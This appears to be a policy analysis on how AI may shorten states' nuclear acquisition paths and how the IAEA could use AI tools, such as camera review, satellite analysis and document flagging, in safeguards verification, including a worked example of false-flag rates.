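| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 |
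| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 |

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not to predict the future. They took the doubling times from general trends in technology. The 25-month doubling time, for example, is the interval between GPT-4 and o3, a later OpenAI model. The scenarios therefore assume that the ability to run a secret nuclear programme improves about as fast as AI does in general, but whether it does is one of the things an analyst would want to find out.

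Even so, the model includes a limit similar to the one in State X's results. Allison and Herzog cap the first index because they think even extremely capable AI could not remove the constraints of material and processing capacity. Raising the cap from 120 to 140 increases the expected number of undetected attempts by about 15% in the fastest scenario, but makes almost no difference in the slowest.

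The path test shows which step would become faster and which input would change, and it distinguishes a state that lacks only knowledge from one that also lacks a suitable industry. A single index can't do either, but the path test leaves out the competition between acquisition and detection and any change in how often governments attempt acquisition. The two methods could give different impressions of the same technology without contradicting each other.

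### Developers' evaluations and the US nuclear agency

AI companies have tested their models' nuclear knowledge, partly with government help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff tried to get the models to provide dangerous information, which is called red teaming. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

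Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and the NNSA moved from testing to prevention after a year. The NNSA provided a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* says that early results from real conversations were also good.

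FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the 96% comes from a test with a little over 300 prompts, which the developers generated artificially to protect users' privacy. The classifier would therefore have made about a dozen mistakes. An analyst cannot use the figure to estimate *r*, because it measures how well the classifier recognises a concerning conversation, not how much time the conversation would have saved.

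The classifier is also less relevant to path analysis than to preventing misuse by individuals. Bajema and Zarka expect states with large resources to be able to develop AI systems and train them on their own data. A filter on a commercial service would not affect those systems, so an analyst studying a state with a strong AI industry should not assume that a company's safeguards will prevent AI from shortening a path.

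Other work by the industry concerns nuclear security, which usually means protecting material and facilities against theft and sabotage, whereas safeguards check what the state itself does. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held workshops on the security of civilian nuclear activities in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and describes them in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026).

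The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, has a section on biological and chemical weapons. That section mentions nuclear weapons only when describing Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous knowledge and abilities in all three fields. Under this policy, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. This was a reasonable basis for precautions, but it does not provide a value for a calculation.

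The review also explains why better evidence is hard to obtain. The most direct method is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Running one on real weapons work could break national security laws or treaties, and publishing the results could be dangerous, so researchers often use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Much of the relevant data is also secret, particularly data on how states use AI. These obstacles are likely to be at least as serious for nuclear work, because governments classify so much of it.

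No one appears to have published a measurement of how much time AI saves a state on any step of an acquisition path. Test scores alone would not show this, because a model could answer every question correctly and still save little time if the state's engineers already knew the answers. A more useful experiment would time experienced teams on ordinary, unclassified engineering projects with and without AI. It would have to record planning and physical work separately and continue until the projects were complete.

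### Why a faster task may not mean a faster sequence

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this kind of experiment in biology, though with novices, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on several laboratory tasks, three of which formed the main sequence.

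Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a participant about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so a small reduction was also possible. If the three tasks in the sequence were independent and AI had the same 1.42-fold effect on each, people with AI would be almost three times as likely to complete all of them (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). But 5.2% of the group with AI completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

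The pattern for time was similar. Participants with AI finished one task about six days sooner, but the time to complete the whole sequence did not differ significantly between the groups. Those with AI also made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as those without it to ask for the right ones.

These percentages represent only four people with AI and five without it, so the trial does not rule out an effect of AI on the sequence. Participants with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps. But the trial gives a good reason not to infer a gain for a whole sequence from a gain on one task.

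The trial's actual figures do not apply to State X. A state has trained engineers, can assign several teams to a project and has years to complete it. The trial mainly measured whether novices succeeded, whereas a path length is the time a successful attempt would take. AI models have also improved since the summer of 2025.

### Actors and activities outside the test

The path test applies only to states, like the IAEA method it is based on. A small group has no declared fuel cycle from which to divert material and no national industry to assess. Bajema and Zarka think AI would mainly give such groups quicker access to basic information, and that acting on it would remain very difficult. Whether they are right matters, but an analyst cannot find out by recalculating State X's paths.

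Bajema and Zarka divide weapons development into five stages: research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. An acquisition path leaves out the last two stages and much of the research. AI might help with that other work without shortening any path, since faster work on weaponisation or delivery would not give the state its material any sooner.

Acquisition path analysis also deliberately leaves out intent. Allison and Herzog suggest that some governments may have held back from developing a weapon because it looked too difficult, and that AI could change their minds. In their model, the rate of attempts can rise as much as fourfold when hiding a programme becomes much easier than detecting it. Path length would not reflect this change. Bajema and Zarka also treat intent as decisive, and warn that greater capability does not automatically lead to a weapon.

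Standard times could be wrong for individual states if some states use AI much better than others. Suppose State Y has the same industry as State X, but its engineers are much better at using AI. If AI removed all the knowledge work for reprocessing in State Y and none in State X, Path A would take 24 months in State Y and 34 in State X. A single standard time halfway between them would give 29 months for both. That would be five months too long for State Y and five months too short for State X, and the group for State Y would put a near-term path in the medium-term class.

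The IAEA could in principle count AI as part of a state's knowledge or as related technology, both on its list of inputs, but its 2025 report does not explain how groups should do this. If groups recorded only whether a state had the necessary knowledge, the estimate would not include a partial saving. They could instead choose their own value of *r* for each state, but that would bring back some of the inconsistency that the IAEA had tried to remove.

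It would be fairer to calculate every state's paths with the same three values of *r*, for example 0, 0.5 and 1. State X's Path A would then take 24 to 34 months, and its Path C 53 to 79. The group would not have to judge how well the state's engineers could use AI. It could see which classifications were sensitive to AI and look for further evidence about those paths first.

### Arms control and biological weapons

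The method becomes harder to apply when the state already has nuclear weapons. In their 2014 exercise on an invented arms control treaty, Allen and colleagues used each node of the graph to represent the form or status of a weapon instead of a form of material, and each edge to represent a process that changed that form or status. A path could begin with a warhead in reserve and end with the same warhead on an aircraft. In their example, a state deployed 660 weapons under a treaty that allowed 500, using only warheads and aircraft it had already declared.

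A state could follow this path without acquiring any new knowledge, so the test would show that AI shortens it little or not at all. Other paths in a country with nuclear weapons, such as secretly producing new warheads, might involve more work, but the state would already have experience of that too. Allen and colleagues also point out that many activities that would be suspicious elsewhere are routine in such a country. An analyst would therefore need new indicators as well as new time estimates.

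The end point would also have to change. Safeguards use the significant quantity, but there is no agreed equivalent for weapons. A few warheads above a limit of 500 might not threaten anyone, yet finding even one could indicate cheating on a larger scale. Allen and colleagues suggest that negotiators might need two quantities, one for detection and another for when a violation affects the balance between the two sides. An analyst would have to choose the quantity before calculating a path length.

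A second workshop, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in July 2015, addressed this choice. The organisers concluded in *Developing a Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Chen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) that detection goals depend mainly on security. How soon inspectors need to detect a violation depends partly on what the other state fears and how well it could respond. Technical specialists must therefore set the goals with political and military leaders. The IAEA can avoid much of this by using the same quantities and time classes for every state.

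Some of the Jülich researchers later extended the graph to cover civil and military nuclear activities, up to the deployment of a weapon. They also proposed using path analysis to evaluate biological weapons verification. A graph of activities could help there too, for example by showing which step occurs on the most paths.

The times and targets would be harder to adapt. Biological work depends much less on rare materials and large facilities than nuclear work does, and Bajema and Zarka note that it overlaps closely with commercial research. Knowledge could therefore account for more of the time than on State X's paths, and the same value of *r* could have a greater effect. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA. A fixed amount of material is also a poor end point, because an organism can multiply. An analyst could estimate how much faster a single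 step might become, but would first have to define where the path ended.

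## What AI changes in the detection of undeclared activities

If AI shortened one of State X's paths, the IAEA would have less time to notice the work. Suppose that in each year of preparation for enrichment on Path C, the IAEA has a 4% chance of noticing it. Over 66 months, the chance of detection is 0.2, as in the existing plan. If AI removed all 26 months of knowledge work, preparation would take 40 months and the chance would fall to 0.13. To restore it to 0.2, the IAEA would have to raise the yearly chance to about 6.5%. The loss would be smaller if most of the visible signs came from buying equipment and building the plant, because that work would take as long as before.

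AI might also help the IAEA raise its yearly chance of detecting undeclared activities. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its November 2026 safeguards symposium includes AI both as a technology to use in verification and as one that could undermine safeguards.

### Tools in use and under test

The IAEA's best-documented use of AI is in reviewing images from its surveillance cameras, which inspectors check for unexpected movements of nuclear material. The IAEA has developed software for this task that uses deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise patterns from many examples. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reports a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on review, but gives no percentage and no rate of missed events.

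*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of more flexible software at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The software uses multimodal models, which handle both images and text, so a reviewer can type a description of what to look for. The researchers tried it on images from a training exercise that resembled those from real safeguards cameras. It processed the images overnight, and the researchers presented the results on the last day. Participants liked the text prompts, but that does not show how many important images the software would miss.

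Satellite images can help the IAEA look for undeclared plants. In 2025 it acquired about 15 commercial images for each state under safeguards. It also uses images streamed online, radar satellites and satellites that often revisit the same place. These services give analysts more images to review, so software that picks out the ones worth examining becomes more useful. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA already used AI to help analyse satellite images and scientific publications when checking whether states' declarations were complete.

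The IAEA also uses machine learning to collect and process open-source information. It wants software to collect more items automatically for an analyst to validate and assess for relevance. In July 2024 the IAEA reported that new technologies had made the review of open sources more effective and efficient, and a year later it reported further gains, but it gave no figures either time. It also uses trade data but does not specify how much of the trade analysis uses AI.

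| Material | Task for AI | Use by the IAEA | Steps in State X it could help detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Find images an inspector should check | Authorised at seven facilities, validated for an eighth | Diversion, misuse of the research reactor |
| Satellite images | Help analysts find relevant features | In use, extent not stated | Undeclared enrichment, reprocessing |
| Scientific literature and other open sources | Collect and prioritise items | In use, with validation by analysts | Any undeclared processing |
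| Trade data | Find relevant transactions | Data in use, role of AI not stated | Undeclared enrichment, reprocessing |

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards has also introduced a chatbot based on a large language model. It runs offline on the IAEA's own computers and helps with administrative work. Other software helps staff transfer declarations from paper into databases. Neither tool directly serves a performance target, but both may leave staff more time for work that does.

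### Saving time and detecting more

In January 2026 the IAEA published an updated list of capabilities for which it wants outside support. Staff rated each candidate capability separately for effectiveness (including meeting technical objectives and detecting signs of concern) and efficiency (including reducing costs and saving time). AI tools for analysing data are among the 17 top priorities. The IAEA has also started SGAi, an initiative to make safeguards more efficient with AI and thereby more effective.

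Greater efficiency makes safeguards more effective only if staff make good use of the time they save. Suppose an inspector needs 200 hours to review a year of images from State X's power reactor, and software reduces this to 50. If the inspector finds the same events as before, the chance of detecting a diversion of spent fuel stays at 0.9 and the coverage of Path A stays at 0.92. Detection improves only if the software reveals events the inspector would have missed, or if the IAEA uses the other 150 hours well.

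The inspector could also review the images sooner. With a review every three months, the inspector might notice a diversion on Path A only a month before State X had the plutonium. With a weekly review, nearly all of the 4 months of processing would remain. The probability of detection might be the same in both cases, but the weekly review would give other governments more time to respond.

The IAEA could instead give the 150 hours to analysts who look for undeclared plants. If this raised the chance of detecting enrichment from 0.2 to 0.4, the coverage of Path C would rise from 0.60 to its goal of 0.70. The same improvement for reprocessing would raise Path A from 0.92 to 0.94 and Path B from 0.84 to 0.88, but both already meet their goals. If AI had meanwhile shortened Path C to 53 months and its goal had risen to 0.80, the chance of detecting enrichment would have to reach 0.6. An evaluation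 group could do this calculation for any tool if it knew the new chance of detection, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance for an undeclared facility.

A tool can also raise the chance of detection without finding new information. The IAEA is building a platform called SGLake to bring together data it now keeps in separate systems. In the earlier example, the platform could help the group see both the discrepancy in State X's uranium accounts and the unusual equipment purchase, and ask about enrichment sooner.

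### Why most flags are false

Signs of undeclared activities are rare, so even accurate software will mostly flag harmless documents. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 documents about State X, of which 10 are relevant to undeclared enrichment. The software flags 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- relevant documents flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- other documents flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

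The software flags about 509 of the 10,000 documents for the analyst, and fewer than 2% of those are relevant. It is still useful because, at three minutes per document, reading the flagged ones takes about 25 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 500.

Whether the software improves detection or only saves time depends on how much the analyst could have read without it. An analyst with 100 hours could read 2,000 documents and, choosing at random, would expect to find two of the ten relevant ones. With the software, the same analyst finds nine in 25 hours. But an analyst with 500 hours could have found all ten without the software, so using it saves 475 hours but misses one relevant document.

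The IAEA can infer almost nothing about a state from the number of flags. If State Y also had 10,000 documents, none of them relevant, the software would flag 500, compared with 509 for State X. If the IAEA treated a high count as a warning, it would suspect both states or neither. An analyst has to read the flagged documents before the group draws any inference or asks a government for an explanation. Checking a false flag takes a few minutes, but a mistaken accusation could damage a state's cooperation with the IAEA.

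The analyst could set the software to flag fewer documents. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% but finds only seven of the ten relevant documents. The analyst reads 107 documents instead of 509 and saves about 20 hours, but misses two more relevant ones. For a step as serious as undeclared enrichment, finding those two documents seems worth the extra 20 hours. The stricter setting might be reasonable for a less important topic on which many documents repeat the same facts.

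Running a second program on the flagged documents would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first program's, about eight relevant documents and 25 others would remain. Two programs that learned from the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Few examples to learn from

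The 90% in the example is an invented figure, and the IAEA would find it hard to measure the real one. If it tested the software on documents from ten known cases and the software recognised nine, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and almost 100%. The IAEA has few known cases of undeclared plants to test on, and a new programme may not leave the same kind of evidence as an old one. Software trained mainly on past centrifuge programmes, for example, might be poor at recognising other enrichment methods.

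Cameras at declared facilities provide far more examples, so inspectors can label thousands of images of ordinary movements and test whether the software finds them. This may help explain why the IAEA has authorised image review at particular facilities but has published nothing as specific about searching for undeclared ones. Even so, the images will rarely include a real diversion.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, describes several ways to work with few examples. Developers could use models that already recognise many kinds of images and need few or no further labelled examples. They could also create artificial training data, provided they then tested the results under real conditions. For satellite images, the experts recommended that the IAEA develop its own benchmarks, because a model that does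 well on ordinary images may do poorly on those that matter for safeguards.

### Confidentiality and explanations

States give the IAEA confidential information about their facilities, so staff cannot simply submit it to a commercial AI service. Running the chatbot offline avoids this problem, but the IAEA then needs its own computers and people to maintain the model. The workshop experts listed information security and limited computing resources among the special constraints on AI in safeguards. Because of these constraints, the IAEA may not be able to use the most capable models, even if a state under its safeguards can.

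The experts also pointed out that smaller, more traditional models can be more transparent than large ones and sometimes perform better on a narrow task. The IAEA might therefore lose little by using a small model that it can run securely to sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

The IAEA must be able to explain a finding when it asks a state about an inconsistency. State X's government could respond to a particular invoice, photograph or measurement, but not to a software estimate that the country has a 70% chance of running an undeclared plant. Software that directs an analyst to the original evidence avoids this difficulty, because the analyst can make the case from the evidence alone. A conclusion that depended on the software's score would face the same objection Russia made about the Secretariat's choice of information.

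Language models also sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible. The experts at the workshop considered such errors unavoidable in these models at the time. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program first finds relevant documents and then writes an answer that cites them. The analyst can check the references but may not notice if the program missed an important document.

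The experts concluded that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. This limits the time the IAEA can save, since someone still has to check the output. It also means the IAEA should measure how well analysts and software perform together. An analyst who has rejected 500 false flags in a row may dismiss the next flag too quickly, even if it is correct.

### Misleading documents

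Open sources can contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an earlier IAEA safeguards symposium, warns that false information, including in scientific literature, could compromise the analysis of open sources. Parada and colleagues add the risk of AI-generated false information, including manipulated satellite images.

Such material could make a peaceful programme look suspicious or take up analysts' time. It also weakens the assumption that separate documents are independent evidence. If nine flagged documents all repeat a single false report, together they provide no more evidence than that report alone. Before counting the documents as separate evidence, analysts need to trace each one to its origin and compare it with information from another source, such as an environmental sample or an inspection.

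The risk of convincing false documents affects the choice of tools, because software that ranks documents by apparent relevance does not establish whether they are true. More of these false documents would produce more flags and more checking, which could take up the time that AI saves in sorting. The IAEA would also need to retest its software from time to time, because a false-flag rate measured in 2025 may be out of date once the documents have changed.

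### How often to redo the analysis

An estimated path length becomes less reliable as the state's capabilities change. If AI sped up these changes, the IAEA's current intervals for reassessing those capabilities might become too long.

The shortest path gives an upper limit on the interval. Suppose State X begins to follow Path A just after a reassessment, and the group notices the change at the next one. The group then needs 12 months to revise its plan and have inspectors act on it. If the path takes *L* months, the interval *T* must satisfy

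*T* + 12 < *L*.

With a path length of 34 months, the interval must be less than 22 months. If AI removed all the knowledge work for reprocessing, Path A would take 24 months and the interval would have to be less than 12 months. Reassessing every 18 months would be frequent enough in the first case but not in the second.

The IAEA could not easily rewrite every state-level approach that often. At its rate of 15 in the year to June 2025, it would need five years to cover the 75 states with the broader conclusion, long enough for State X to complete Path A or Path B. But it can reassess a state's capabilities without rewriting the whole approach, and it can adjust inspections each year through the annual implementation plan. New templates and automation have also made path analyses and state-level approaches quicker to prepare.

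If a new AI model made a certain kind of engineering faster in every state, the IAEA could revise the standard time for that work and use its software to recalculate every path. In *Prioritization of Emerging Technologies as Impacting the Field of International Nuclear Safeguards*, Moussa, Solodov and Horowitz (2021) propose a method that could help the IAEA decide when to do this. Experts grade the likelihood and impact of each use of a technology, with separate scores for uses that strengthen safeguards and uses that challenge them. The researchers recommend updating the assessment periodically. The scores cannot be converted into months, but the IAEA could review its standard times if the scores for challenges rise.

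Other changes, such as a new research institute or an unexpected purchase, concern a single state. The group could act on these when it learns of them instead of waiting for a fixed date. The IAEA has expanded its use of continuous monitoring alerts, which could prompt such action if analysts checked them before anyone changed the plan. Recalculating after every alert would be wasteful, because path lengths are too uncertain for small changes to mean much.

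The group could decide in advance which changes would justify redoing the analysis at once. Path A is 10 months from the near-term class, so an alert suggesting that State X had shortened reprocessing by two months could wait for the next scheduled reassessment, but one suggesting a nine-month reduction would justify immediate reanalysis.
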